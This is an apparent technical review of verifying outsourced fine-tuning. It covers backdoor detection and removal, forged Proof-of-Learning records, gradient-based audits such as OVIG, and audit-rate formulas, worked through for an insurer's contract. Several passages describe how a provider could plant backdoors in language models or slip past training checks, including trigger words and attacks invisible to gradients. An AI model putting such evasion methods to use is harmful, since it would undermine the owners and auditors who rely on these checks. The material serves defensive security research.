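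Evading a detector can have drawbacks for the attacker. *CSO-LLM* (2026) describes a detector that searches for words that push a model towards one answer, discounting words that naturally belong with that answer. Against a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, an adaptive attacker used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for "positive". The search missed this trigger, but the backdoor spread to other positive words, which changed the answer 42% of the time in the median case, compared with 13% for an ordinary trigger. A simple filter that removes out-of-place words from the input also stopped the attack, though it reduced normal accuracy by 4%.

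An alarm from any of these tools is worth investigating, particularly if the candidate trigger works. A clean result is much weaker evidence if the provider could have run the same tools before delivering the model.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Instead of searching for a backdoor, an owner could try to remove any that exists by training the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this for at least 1,700 steps with their language-switching backdoor, and it faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can prevent even this by converting the network into an equivalent one, with one extra layer, that gradient descent does not change. An owner who checked the architecture against the declared one should notice the extra layer.

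*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites work in which a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved the removal of backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs a model's internal values while teaching it to behave well. The paper also cites detectors that read the internal values while the model is running. In controlled tests, these gave a model about to misbehave a higher score than one behaving normally in more than 99% of comparisons. Such a detector could protect the insurer once the model is in use, but the results come from backdoors that researchers planted themselves.

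Undoing the changes that a scanner has found may not remove the backdoor either. Khilar took all the weights that the scanner had read and restored them to their starting values, but the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. The scanner had found a trace of the trigger in weights that the backdoor did not depend on.

Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that does not change the weights. The owner runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each input and averages the answers, which cancels any backdoor whose trigger is small compared with the alterations. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can use a larger trigger, and larger alterations make the model less accurate. The defence suits images and numerical data better than the insurer's letters, where the trigger may be a whole phrase.

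Without the trigger, the insurer also can't tell whether any of these treatments has worked. It could use its 1,000 letters to measure how much the treatment had reduced normal accuracy, but the backdoor did not affect that score even before treatment.

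## Estimating what shows in the training record

A corrupted run may leave nothing visible in the finished model, but it is harder to hide from a verifier who replays parts of the training record. On most hardware, honest replays don't always match the record to the last digit, so the verifier has to either set a tolerance or find a way to remove the differences. If honest replays always matched exactly, the verifier could compare hashes, and any mismatch would mean a corrupted step or, rarely, a faulty chip.

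### Why honest runs disagree

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, show how the order of addition can change a result, using the numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding them in that order gives about 23.3828144. Adding 10.02 and 0.2 first gives 23.3828125, because the computer rounds at a different point. These results differ by about 0.000002, but in the 16-bit format the first rounds to 23.390625 and the second to 23.375, a difference of about 0.016. With 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2, the order also changes the 32-bit result, but rounding to 16 bits removes the difference.

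Each number in a gradient is a sum of many products. A GPU splits each sum among its computing units and combines the partial results. Different GPU models have different numbers of units, so they split the work differently. Memory delays also affect which part finishes first. Software settings can force one type of GPU to use the same order every time, but they don't make the results match across types. Srivastava and colleagues found that models trained on three GPU types still differed, even with these settings on and the same software version and random seed.

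Differences between repeated training runs grow because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, trained an image classifier for 78,000 steps, then repeated the training from the same starting weights with the same batches. They measured the error as the distance between the original and repeated models, divided by the distance between two independently trained models. Repeating one step gave an error of about 0.001, while repeating the whole run gave 0.955, almost as large as if the models had been trained independently. Deterministic settings reduced the error to 0.569, but they required much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

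A verifier that allows for this error therefore has to replay short intervals from recorded checkpoints, instead of retraining the model and comparing the final weights. Short intervals keep the differences that arise in honest training well below those an attack would cause.

### Proof-of-Learning and how it failed

Jia and colleagues built the first well-known check of this kind. They wanted to let a developer prove that it had trained a model and not stolen it, and to let an owner check work done by other machines. The trainer saves the weights every k steps, along with the batches, settings and signatures of the data. The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the next k steps and accepts the interval if

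d(W(t+k), W′(t+k)) ≤ δ

where W(t+k) stands for the recorded weights, W′(t+k) for the verifier's own result, d for a measure of distance and δ for the tolerance. The usual distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance has to be larger than honest numerical error but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models.

To save work, the verifier checks only the few largest updates in each pass through the data. Jia and colleagues expected a forged record to contain sudden jumps, since honest updates are usually small. They also argued that inventing a valid history from the final weights alone would take at least as much computation as training the model.

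Other researchers disputed this in 2022 with attacks that altered the training data to keep each replayed update close to zero. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included most of the method's inventors, tried to reproduce these attacks in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022, published at a conference in 2023). One attack never worked for them, and another worked only with long intervals and a generous tolerance, settings the verifier could refuse to use. But they also found two new attacks that took much less computation.

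The simpler attack records points on a straight line from some starting weights to the final ones as checkpoints. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01 and the attacker wants to show how a weight went from 0 to 0.5. It records 100 equal moves of 0.005 and claims a learning rate close to zero. When the verifier replays an interval, its weight hardly moves, so it ends up about 0.005 from the next recorded value. That is within the tolerance, so an attacker who did no training passes even if the verifier checks all 100 intervals.

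The other attack exploits the rule about large updates. If the verifier checks the five largest updates in each pass, the attacker computes five large updates properly and invents the rest. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the verifier picked the five honest updates every time. Choosing the updates at random after the provider has committed to its record prevents this.

The insurer's provider could not use the straight-line attack in this form, because the declared procedure fixes the learning rate and the batches. However, many training runs reduce the learning rate towards zero near the end, so a tolerance that suits the start of training can be larger than an entire honest update late in the run. If an honest interval would then move the weight by −0.001 and the provider records a move of +0.005, the difference of 0.006 still passes.

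Fang and colleagues therefore suggest scaling the tolerance with the size of the update. They tested a rule that the difference between the recorded and replayed updates must be smaller than either update, and it stopped all the attacks known at the time. The rule also prevents the two updates from pointing more than 60 degrees apart. That is strict enough to expose an invented history, but a provider could still pass if it trained honestly and added a small push towards a backdoor. Fang and colleagues could not prove that any tolerance was the best possible, because nobody has an exact description of honest numerical error. If honest errors and forged updates overlap in size, no tolerance can accept all the honest errors and reject all the forged updates.

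### Removing the numerical differences

If honest runs matched exactly, the verifier would not need to allow a tolerance that the attacker could exploit. The easiest way for the insurer to try this is to specify a GPU type, a software version and deterministic settings in the declared procedure, and have the verifier use the same ones. The insurer would need to test this on a short run first, because deterministic settings left more than half of the error in Jia and colleagues' experiment.

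This approach limits verifiers to those with the same hardware. Srivastava and colleagues wanted to let an auditor use a different GPU. In their method, the provider and the auditor both compute in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after each operation, such as one layer of the network. Most differences between GPUs appear only in the extra digits, so rounding removes them.

Rounding fails to make the provider's and auditor's results match when a result lies almost halfway between two permitted values. If the computers were rounding to whole numbers, and the provider got 2.499 while the auditor got 2.501, the provider would round down to 2 and the auditor up to 3. In such cases the provider records "down", and the auditor rounds down too. But following a recorded direction can cause an error when the results are close to a permitted value. If the provider got 2.001 and the auditor 1.999,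 both would round to 2 on their own, but if the auditor followed the provider and rounded down, it would get 1. The provider therefore records a direction only when its result is far enough from a permitted value.

The provider writes this log, so it could record false rounding directions. The auditor can limit the damage by rejecting a recorded direction when the auditor's own result isn't close to halfway between two rounded values. Even without that check, a false entry can change a number by no more than about one unit in its last digit at 32-bit precision.

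Once the two sides can reproduce each other's results exactly, they can compare hashes instead of weights. If the final hashes differ, they repeatedly halve the range of checkpoints to find the first one where they disagree. With a checkpoint after each of the insurer's 1,875 steps, that takes about 11 comparisons. A judge then has to rerun only the disputed step to tell whether the provider cheated or the auditor raised a false alarm.

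Srivastava and colleagues replayed training exactly across three types of Nvidia GPU, both from scratch and when fine-tuning. They used ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, both tiny by current standards. The auditor has to repeat the whole run, and many GPUs are much slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at 32-bit. The log also needs storage, although Srivastava and colleagues estimate that Proof-of-Learning would need more than 140 times as much to achieve a low error rate by comparing weights at every step.

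*Verde* (2025) instead fixes the order of operations with a software library, RepOps, so that honest trainers get the same answer. The owner gives the job to several trainers, and a referee resolves any disagreement by finding where their computations diverge. This works as long as at least one trainer is honest. The owner has to pay for at least two complete runs and for the trainers' time in disputes. The owner also has to find trainers that are unlikely to collude or share a fault, which rules out two companies renting the same data centre.

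Fixing the order can also slow training, because a GPU can no longer use the order that best suits its hardware. Srivastava and colleagues say that earlier software of this kind was significantly less efficient. An owner would need to measure the slowdown on its own model before including such a library in the declared procedure.

### OVIG's limits on gradient differences

OVIG is meant to measure how much honest runs differ. The provider saves a checkpoint every s steps. For each interval drawn for audit, the verifier replays the s steps from the recorded starting checkpoint to get its own weights. At the end of the interval, it computes two new gradients on the same batch, one at its own weights and one at the weights the provider recorded, and compares them number by number. Neither is a gradient the provider used during training.

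To set the limits, the owner or someone it trusts runs a short stretch of honest training, such as five intervals. Su and colleagues repeated such runs on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD. For each number in the gradient, they recorded the largest honest difference between devices, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradient. They summarised these differences at 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. (The 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the differences do not exceed.) Multiplying each percentile by a safety factor of 3 gives the limits, which the owner publishes before training. An interval fails if either kind of difference exceeds its limit at any percentile.

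A small example shows why the check uses percentiles instead of one overall distance. Suppose a gradient has ten numbers, and the honest differences are 0.001 for nine of them and 0.010 for the other. With a safety factor of 3, the limit is 0.003 at the median and 0.030 at the maximum. Suppose an attacker then shifts six of the numbers by 0.008 and leaves differences of 0.001 in the other four. The overall distance is about 0.020, which is under the 0.031 that a distance check with the same safety factor would allow. The percentile check rejects the interval because the median difference is 0.008, above the limit of 0.003.

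For large models, the verifier can check a random sample of the gradient. In one test on Qwen3-4B, checking 200,000 of about 25 million numbers cut the time to compute the percentiles from 7.3 to 0.04 seconds and gave almost the same limits. The provider learns which numbers are in the sample only after it has committed to its record. A sample this size would probably miss a change confined to ten numbers, since it would include at least one of them only about 8% of the time. Such an attack would be difficult, though, because changing the weights usually affects many numbers in the gradient.

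Longer intervals between checkpoints save storage. For a run of a million steps that trained about 25 million of Qwen's weights, keeping a checkpoint at every step took 90.6 tebibytes, while keeping one every 2,000 steps took 46.5 gibibytes. The insurer's run has 1,875 steps, so with an interval of 2,000, any audit would repeat the whole job. With intervals of 100 steps, the insurer could choose which of 19 intervals to audit.

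Su and colleagues also calculated that the rounding log would need about 1,149 times as much storage as OVIG and add 4.75 times as much verification work. Their example favours OVIG because they trained only a small part of the model, while the log had to cover operations throughout it.

### False rejections and attack results

Su and colleagues tested limits based on the first 100 steps, without the safety factor, on two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. In each test, the limits rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. Su and colleagues then restored the safety factor and used limits measured in one setting to check honest training in another.

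Changing the trained layers or the maximum input length led to a false rejection rate of at most 0.1%. In tests on three GPUs, using limits from one GPU to check replays on another caused no false rejections. The worst result came from changing the data, when limits measured on mathematical problems rejected 1.1% of honest intervals from a model trained on general instructions. The reverse change caused no false rejections.

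A rate of 1.1% could be a serious problem, since the provider loses its payment if a single interval fails. If a verifier checked 50 intervals and errors were spread evenly, an honest provider would have about a 42% chance of failing. The insurer should therefore measure its limits on its own letters. These transfer tests also replayed only one step at a time, so they don't show how well limits for longer intervals carry over to new data.

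The check caught the three computation-saving shortcuts described earlier and slight changes to the input. In each test, Su and colleagues altered 200 of 1,000 intervals, and the check rejected exactly those 200. With one-step intervals, the differences were typically about 700 to 2.4 million times the limit, so slightly different limits would not have changed the result.

The attacker described earlier, which adds a multiple of a malicious gradient to the honest one, is harder to catch. In these tests it searched for the largest multiple that still passed the check. Without a check, it had changed 86% of the chosen answers on Qwen3-4B and all of them on ResNet-152. It did as well on BERT-large, a language model used as a text classifier. With OVIG's check, it changed none of the 100 answers on any model.

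On Qwen, the check limited the multiple to about one millionth. Over 100 attacked steps, the attack typically closed about one 70,000th of the gap between the right and wrong answers. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, the attacker would need about seven million steps to change a typical answer. That is reassuring about attackers who hide many small changes within the tolerance, at least if they use this method.

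Su and colleagues also tested the same attacker against other checks. One looks for signs that the model has memorised the data it has just trained on, but it did not help, and the attack still changed 86% of Qwen's answers. Another compares the model's behaviour with that of six honestly trained copies, and reduced the success rate to 64%. A third, based on Proof-of-Learning, limits the distance between the recorded and replayed weights. The table shows how often the attack succeeded against this third check and against OVIG as the intervals lengthened.

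| Steps per interval | BERT, distance check | Qwen3-4B, distance check | ResNet-152, distance check | All three models, OVIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% | 0% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Differences between honest runs accumulate over a longer interval, so the distance check has to allow larger distances, which the attacker can exploit. How much this helps the attacker depends heavily on the model. BERT never went above 11%, while ResNet was already at 60% with one-step intervals.

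The 100% for Qwen is higher than the 86% that the same attack achieved with no check. A check can't make an attack stronger, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way, perhaps in the number of attacked steps. The 100% result is evidence that the distance check was ineffective at that interval length, but the longer interval may not explain all of the rise from 31%.

### Attacks the tests leave out

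The zeros in the table are for one kind of attack, in which the attacker could adjust only the strength of the malicious gradient, not its direction. A more capable attacker could choose a direction that changed each percentile as little as possible, or spread its changes to look like ordinary numerical error. Even for the attack that Su and colleagues tried, 100 failures don't prove that the success rate is zero. An attack that worked 3% of the time would fail 100 times in a row in about one experiment in 20.

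The attacked steps were also the first 100 of the run. Honest gradient differences are usually largest early in training, but the limits are fixed. A provider that attacked late in the run would have more room between the honest differences and the limits, and the model would have less time to unlearn the change. The limits on relative differences may offset some of this, because they allow smaller absolute differences as the gradients shrink. Fang and colleagues had already criticised Proof-of-Learning for using a constant tolerance, so late attacks would be an obvious next test.

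The comparison with other methods is also limited because Su and colleagues built their own versions of the competing checks, which they say are not full reproductions. Their distance check uses the largest distance seen between honest runs, and they did not test the scaled tolerance that Fang and colleagues proposed. Their formula for the distance check has no safety factor, though, so they did not make it look worse by giving it a looser limit than OVIG's. The results are good evidence against using a single fixed distance over long intervals, but not against every check that compares weights.

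The most important gap is that OVIG claims to detect only deviations that change the gradient at the trained weights. Su and colleagues prove that the difference between the gradients at two sets of weights equals the difference in the weights multiplied by the average curvature of the loss between them, where curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. They present this as an advantage over comparing weights, because the check is more sensitive to changes that affect the declared task. But where the loss is flat, even a large change in the weights has almost no effect on the gradient, and a backdoor is meant to have no effect on ordinary data.

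Suppose the provider is training all the weights of a language model, including the list of numbers that represents each word in the input. If a word doesn't occur in the batch used for the check, the model doesn't use that word's numbers, unless it is one of the models that also use them to produce output. The provider could alter the numbers for an unusual word in its trigger just before recording a checkpoint, and both gradients would be identical. The provider knows which batch the check will use because the owner publishes the batch order in advance. OVIG's published procedure compares the gradients and the optimizer state at the end of an interval, but not the weights, so this change would pass even if the verifier replayed that interval.

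Su and colleagues did not test such an attack. The attack would not work in this form against a LoRA job that leaves the word representations fixed, because OVIG requires frozen weights to stay the same. The added LoRA weights could still have directions in which the loss on the checking batch is nearly flat, and nobody has measured how much an attacker could do with those directions.

An owner could narrow the gap by comparing the weights as well as the gradients, with a separate tolerance for each layer so that a large change to a few weights isn't hidden in the total. Liu and Sharma keep a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update, which also doesn't depend on the checking batch. The verifier could also compute the two gradients on an extra batch, chosen at random after the provider commits to its record. The provider then couldn't tailor its changes to a known batch, but an ordinary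 batch would still be unlikely to contain the trigger.

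## Setting the integrity goal

Suppose the insurer's contract requires the provider to "train the model securely". If a verifier replayed 5% of the steps and found nothing wrong, neither side could tell whether the provider had complied. An integrity goal replaces that wording with a definition of cheating and two probabilities.

### The general form

For every attacker in a stated class,

P(the verifier accepts a model that the declared procedure did not produce) ≤ e

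and for every honest provider,

P(the verifier rejects the run) ≤ h

Cryptographers call the first condition *soundness* and the second *completeness*. Either is easy to meet on its own, since a verifier that rejects every model has e = 0 and one that accepts every model has h = 0. The probabilities come from the verifier's random choice of what to check and from numerical differences between runs, and do not depend on how many providers are dishonest.

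Soundness is much harder to establish than a good test result because it must hold for every attacker, including one who uses an attack nobody has thought of. An experiment covers only the attacks that the researchers tried. A proof can cover the rest, but only as far as its assumptions hold.

The goal must also define which models the declared procedure could have produced, because honest runs on different chips end with different weights. Su and colleagues count every run that follows the published task on supported hardware as honest. OVIG cannot directly test whether a run meets this definition, so its goal covers only "gradient-visible" deviations, which push the gradient differences past its tolerance.

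Liu and Sharma prove a theorem of this general form for Witnesses. An honest record always passes, and a record with k or more invalid updates passes with probability at most xᵏ, where x is the maximum probability that a record with one invalid update passes. If the verifier challenges 1% of the updates and the attack changes the optimizer state, x is 0.99. A record with 100 invalid updates then passes at most 37% of the time, and one with 500 at most 0.7%.

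The theorem gives much less protection against an attacker who changes only the weights and leaves the weights' fingerprint unchanged. A challenge then compares one randomly chosen weight. If the change touched 100 of a model's 100 million weights, the proven chance of catching that update would be 1 in 100 million. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, detection was nearly certain whenever enough data was altered to poison a model, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

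Completeness depends on how many intervals the verifier checks, because OVIG rejects the whole run if any checked interval fails. A million-step run with 2,000-step intervals has 500 intervals, and a 5% audit replays 25. If one honest interval among the 500 would fail, the audit has a 5% chance of picking it. Su and colleagues assume an h of 0.5% for a whole job and call this conservative. In their tests of limits carried over from other settings, the false rejection rate averaged 0.055% per interval, or about 1.4% over 25 intervals. The insurer therefore needs an estimate of h for the whole audit, not for one interval.

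### Six possible goals

| Goal | Excludes | Permits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact execution | Any step with a different result from the declared one | Bad data or settings supplied by the owner | Identical arithmetic on both sides, or a cryptographic proof |
| Execution within a tolerance | Steps that differ by more than the tolerance | Smaller changes, and changes the check does not measure | Replay, and honest runs to measure the tolerance |
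| Detection with a set probability | Attacks on at least a stated number of steps, except with probability e | Attacks on fewer steps | Replay of a random share of the run |
| Bounded influence per step | Replacing the model in one step | Slow attacks over many steps | Some accuracy, and a trusted place to clip |
| Cheating made unprofitable | Providers that only want money | Intruders, saboteurs and anyone with enough to gain | Deposits, and verifiers with a reason to check |
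| A model free of bad behaviour | Harm from any source | Nothing in principle, but untested behaviour in practice | Testing that can never be complete |

Srivastava and colleagues use a rounding log to check for exact execution, but the auditor has to repeat the whole run. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical certificate that a computation was correct, which the verifier can check without redoing the work or seeing the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per LoRA step on 2,048 tokens, and under 200 milliseconds to check the final proof.

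At that rate, the insurer's 1,875 steps would need about 9 to 16 hours of proving. But 2,048 tokens would allow only 64 for each of the 32 letters in a batch, so the real time would probably be longer. The provider would also have to train with simplified arithmetic, which raised perplexity by 2–3% in the tests. These are the team's own figures. Liu and Sharma consider such proofs usually too slow to be practical, and Su and colleagues call them costly and hard to deploy for routine training of large models.

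GINN (Asvadishirehjini et al.) aims to keep an attacker's chance of changing the result undetected below 0.001, which means a detection probability above 0.999. It also clips gradients to limit the influence of each training step, so an attacker has to corrupt more steps. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, tightening the clipping limit from 2 to 0.0005 raised the number of corrupted steps needed for a backdoor from 280 to 2,540. However, honest training with the tighter limit reached only about 61% accuracy, compared with 72% under looser limits. On a smaller image dataset, tight clipping did little harm once the learning rate suited the task. The 0.999 figure assumes that an attacker must corrupt a minimum number of steps, so a more efficient attack than those tested would be caught less often.

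Witnesses also aims to detect corrupted updates with a set probability, but doesn't limit how much one update can change. When 1% of updates were challenged, it slowed training of a model with two billion weights by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory.

OVIG combines a tolerance, random detection and a financial penalty. At an audit fraction of 5%, a provider that corrupts one interval escapes detection 95% of the time. Su and colleagues accept this because they rely on the deposit to make cheating unprofitable. In their example, the audit added 14.3% to the computation.

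*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) gives a short proof that paid verifiers have no financial reason to check if they expect providers to be honest. When the provider is honest, a verifier reports "success" whether they do all the checking or none, and doing none saves the cost of checking.

A reward for catching cheats helps only if cheating is common enough. Suppose checking one part of a run costs a verifier 2 dollars and catching a cheat pays 100 dollars more than reporting success. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of finding a cheat exceeds 2%. If 1% of providers cheat, the verifier earns more by approving everything. OVIG assumes both that its participants maximise their profits and that most of its committee checks honestly, but these assumptions can conflict. An owner could reduce the problem by mixing in test jobs with planted errors, so that a verifier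 who skipped the checks would risk being exposed.

### Certifying the process or testing the behaviour

The insurer wants a model that sorts letters correctly, but a certificate for the training process does not guarantee one. If the insurer's letters were already poisoned, training on them exactly as declared would still pass every check. A certificate may not cover the starting weights either. Liu and Sharma make no claim about them and rely on the verifier to inspect them, although inspection can miss a backdoor.

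A behaviour test can catch harm whatever its source, and it still works when the provider keeps its training method secret. It also accepts harmless deviations, whereas a process check might reject a good model because a faulty chip had slightly changed one step.

Behaviour can also take less computation to certify. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every update from proofs of one property, such as that every gradient was clipped. Another kind of proof shows that a model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by an auditor, and the computation needed does not grow with the number of training steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a "proof of training" in which the provider proves the score its hidden weights achieve on a list of evaluation texts. A provider that had planted a backdoor could produce such a proof without lying, so an owner offered a "proof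 of training" should ask exactly what it proves.

Relying on the model's behaviour is risky because the owner can only test the inputs it thinks of. If the model made no mistakes on 1,000 letters, the insurer could be 95% confident that it would get fewer than about 0.3% of similar letters wrong. But the insurer still wouldn't know how the model would handle a letter written by someone who knows the trigger. Checking the training process doesn't require knowing the trigger, because a forged gradient is wrong whatever the attacker's goal.

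A contract with the provider should therefore require that the training process be carried out correctly. A third party can check step 1,204 by recomputing it, but no test can prove that a model is free of bad behaviour. The provider also can't be responsible for poisoned data that the insurer supplied, so the insurer has to check its letters and test the finished model separately. If the insurer can do only one kind of check, it should choose according to the attacker it fears most. Process certificates are the better choice against a provider that might plant a backdoor, because behaviour tests do little to detect one. If the main worry is a dishonest labelling contractor, the insurer should test behaviour, since a process certificate does nothing against bad labels.

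### How far to trust an accepted model

A detection probability of 0.999 does not mean that 99.9% of accepted models are clean. The share of clean models also depends on how many providers cheat. Let c be the share of providers that cheat and d the probability of detecting a cheat. The share of accepted models that are corrupted is

c(1 − d) / [c(1 − d) + (1 − c)(1 − h)]

The table applies this to 100,000 jobs where 1% of providers cheat and the verifier never rejects an honest run.

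| | Detection probability 0.999 | Detection probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted models rejected | 999 | 50 |
| Corrupted models accepted | 1 | 950 |
| Honest models accepted | 99,000 | 99,000 |
| Corrupted share of accepted models | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 105 |

If 1% of providers cheat and nothing is checked, 1 in 100 accepted models will be corrupted. OVIG reports a detection probability of 0.05 for a provider that corrupts a single interval at a 5% audit fraction, which hardly lowers that share. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the deposit, which discourages providers from cheating. If the deposit cut the share of cheats from 1% to 0.01%, about 1 accepted model in 10,500 would be corrupted. These shares are illustrative, because nobody has measured how many training providers cheat.

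The same arithmetic applies to rejected models. If h is 0.5%, the verifier rejects 495 of the 99,000 honest runs. At a detection probability of 0.05, it rejects 50 corrupted runs, so about 91% of the rejected runs are honest. At a detection probability of 0.999, about a third of them are honest. A failed check is therefore a reason to investigate further before punishing the provider.

### What else the goal must settle

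A provider could train one model honestly and deliver another. Liu and Sharma cover this with a second soundness condition, which requires that even if every recorded update is valid, the verifier accepts a file from outside the record with only a negligible probability. The owner can accidentally break the link between the record and the delivered file. If the insurer has the provider compress the weights to run on cheaper chips, the compressed file's hash will match no checkpoint. The insurer should either compress the weights itself or include compression in the declared procedure.

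The provider could also deliver an old model as a new one. Suppose the insurer orders a model in January and another in June, and the provider sends back the January model with its genuine certificate. GINN's signature covers the hashes of the weights and dataset, a version number and the customer's public key. If the letters in the dataset had changed, the dataset hash would expose the old model. If only the learning rate had changed, the insurer would have to notice that the version number was old. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues leave to other research any attacks that return the TEE itself to an earlier state. Witnesses uses a *nonce*, a number used only once, to tie each record to one attempt.

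An attempt can also end without a result. If the verifier asks for a checkpoint that would expose a corrupted step, the provider could claim to have lost it. OVIG assumes that the provider keeps its evidence available, so a contract based on OVIG needs a deadline and a penalty for missing files. The contract also needs to limit restarts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of escaping detection and failed attempts carry no penalty, a provider that tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting a corrupted model accepted.

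Liu and Sharma count an aborted run as a rejection. They add that at a 1% check rate, a cheating provider would need about 100 full runs on average before one passed. That figure holds only for an attacker who corrupts about 460 updates per run. An attacker who corrupts a single update has at least a 99% chance of escaping detection on the first attempt. Counting every aborted run as a rejection would also penalize honest providers for ordinary interruptions. Meta's Llama 3 run had more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. The integrity goal should therefore allow a run to resume from its last committed checkpoint.

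After a failed check, GINN withholds its signature and OVIG penalises the provider, but neither response shows whether an attack or a broken chip caused the failure. The referee in *Verde* can narrow a dispute to one operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, by comparing hashes of the inputs and outputs. It then repeats only that operation, which takes far less memory than a whole training step. Comparing hashes doesn't work when the check allows a tolerance, so a second verifier would then have to replay the interval on another machine.

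### A complete goal for the insurer

The insurer and its provider could agree on the following terms:

1. The provider will fine-tune the public model with hash A on the 20,000 letters with hash B, in 1,875 steps. The file with hash C fixes the software, GPU type, number formats, learning rates, batch order and seeds. The optimizer's averages start at zero.
2. The attacker may control all the provider's machines and staff, and knows these terms. It cannot break the hash function and does not control the insurer or the verifier. It learns which steps the verifier will replay only after committing to the full training record.
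3. A step is corrupted if its weights or optimizer averages differ from those of an honest replay by more than the tolerances in file D. The insurer measures these on honest runs and publishes them before training.
4. If an attacker corrupts one or more steps, the verifier accepts the model with probability at most 1%, counting all attempts together.
5. If the provider trains honestly, the verifier rejects the run with probability at most 1%, including rejections caused by faulty hardware.
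6. The insurer issues a random job number, which the provider includes in every commitment. The verifier accepts only a file that matches the last checkpoint committed under that number.
7. The provider supplies any checkpoint that the verifier requests within 48 hours, and a missing one counts as a failed check. An interrupted run may resume only from its last committed checkpoint.
8. If a check fails, a second verifier replays the same steps on another machine. If it also finds a mismatch, the insurer discards the model and withholds payment. The provider may try once more at its own expense, on different hardware. A second failure ends the contract.
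9. These terms do not cover poisoned letters, a backdoor in the public model, leaks of data or changes smaller than the tolerances.

Because the provider gets two attempts, the chance of accepting a corrupted model on each attempt must be no more than about 0.5%. If 1% of providers cheat, about 1 accepted model in 10,000 would then be corrupted.

The fourth term is hard to meet because it covers even a single corrupted step. To catch one step with a probability of 99.5%, the verifier has to replay almost the whole run. That may be practical for the insurer's 1,875 steps. For a much longer job, an owner could change "one or more steps" to "at least 500 steps" and replay far fewer, but the owner would then need evidence that an attacker couldn't do serious harm by corrupting 499.

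## Working out how many steps to audit

A verifier can catch an attack on 500 steps with 99.5% probability by replaying about 1% of the run, but catching an attack on a single step with the same probability requires replaying almost all of it. The owner therefore has to work out the smallest number of steps an attacker needs to corrupt, which is much harder than calculating the probability.

### The audit formula

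Suppose the verifier decides separately for each step whether to replay it, with probability p, and the provider learns nothing about these choices until it has committed to its record. The verifier then misses one corrupted step with probability 1 − p, and all of k corrupted steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Solving for p gives the audit rate needed for a chosen detection probability:

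p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)

The table applies this to a detection probability of 0.999.

| Corrupted steps (k) | Audit rate (p) | Steps replayed in the insurer's run of 1,875 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 1,873 |
| 5 | 75% | 1,404 |
| 20 | 29% | 548 |
| 100 | 6.7% | 125 |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 13 |

The fraction of steps the verifier has to replay does not depend on the length of the run. If an attacker needs to corrupt 100 steps, the verifier has to replay 6.7% of the run, whether the run has 1,875 steps or a million. For a million steps, that is 67,000.

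A verifier can also draw a fixed number of steps, so the amount of work is known in advance. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives the exact probabilities for this case. With 10 steps drawn from a run of 200, the verifier catches at least one corrupted step 5.00% of the time if one step is corrupted, 22.83% if five are and 40.85% if ten are. The formula above, with p at 5%, gives 5.00%, 22.62% and 40.13%, so the choice between the two methods makes little difference at low audit rates.

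Both versions assume that a replay always exposes a corrupted step. If a replay exposes it only with probability r, the verifier should replace p with p × r. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural network computations, makes this kind of adjustment. When audits and voluntary challenges have a combined rate of 5%, it puts the chance of catching a cheat at 4.995%, because a check can fail one time in a thousand.

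Audit failures can be much more common when the tolerance is loose. In *SciCheck* (2026), a verifier replays ten randomly chosen segments of a scientist's training run. If the scientist invented 10% of the segments, the run passes at most 35% of the time, and if half are invented, at most 0.1%. Of the 22 invented runs that passed in tests, 21 did so because the verifier drew no invented segments. In the other run, the verifier drew a partly invented segment, but the first 35 of its 50 steps were genuine, and its error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65.

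### GINN's theorem

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues derive nearly the same rule by fixing the number of checks and treating the corruption as random. In their Theorem 1, each step of a run is corrupt with probability q and the TEE checks n steps. All n are clean with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so a detection probability of P requires

n ≥ log(1 − P) / log(1 − q)

The audit rate is n divided by the number of steps in the run. The theorem subtracts 1 from n before dividing, to allow for rounding, but this hardly matters in practice. A second theorem gives almost the same audit rate for a faster check of matrix multiplications, which has a tiny chance of passing a wrong result.

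The theorem agrees with the audit formula when both q and p are small, but it can overstate the number of checks needed on short runs. With a corruption rate of 0.5% and a detection probability of 0.9999, it requires about 1,837 checks however long the run is. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues describe this as checking 1% of the work on a large dataset such as ImageNet, which is right for a run of about 184,000 steps, but it is 98% of the insurer's 1,875 steps. The insurer would do better to use the number of corrupted steps in the audit formula. That number is about nine (0.5% of 1,875), which gives an audit rate of 64%.

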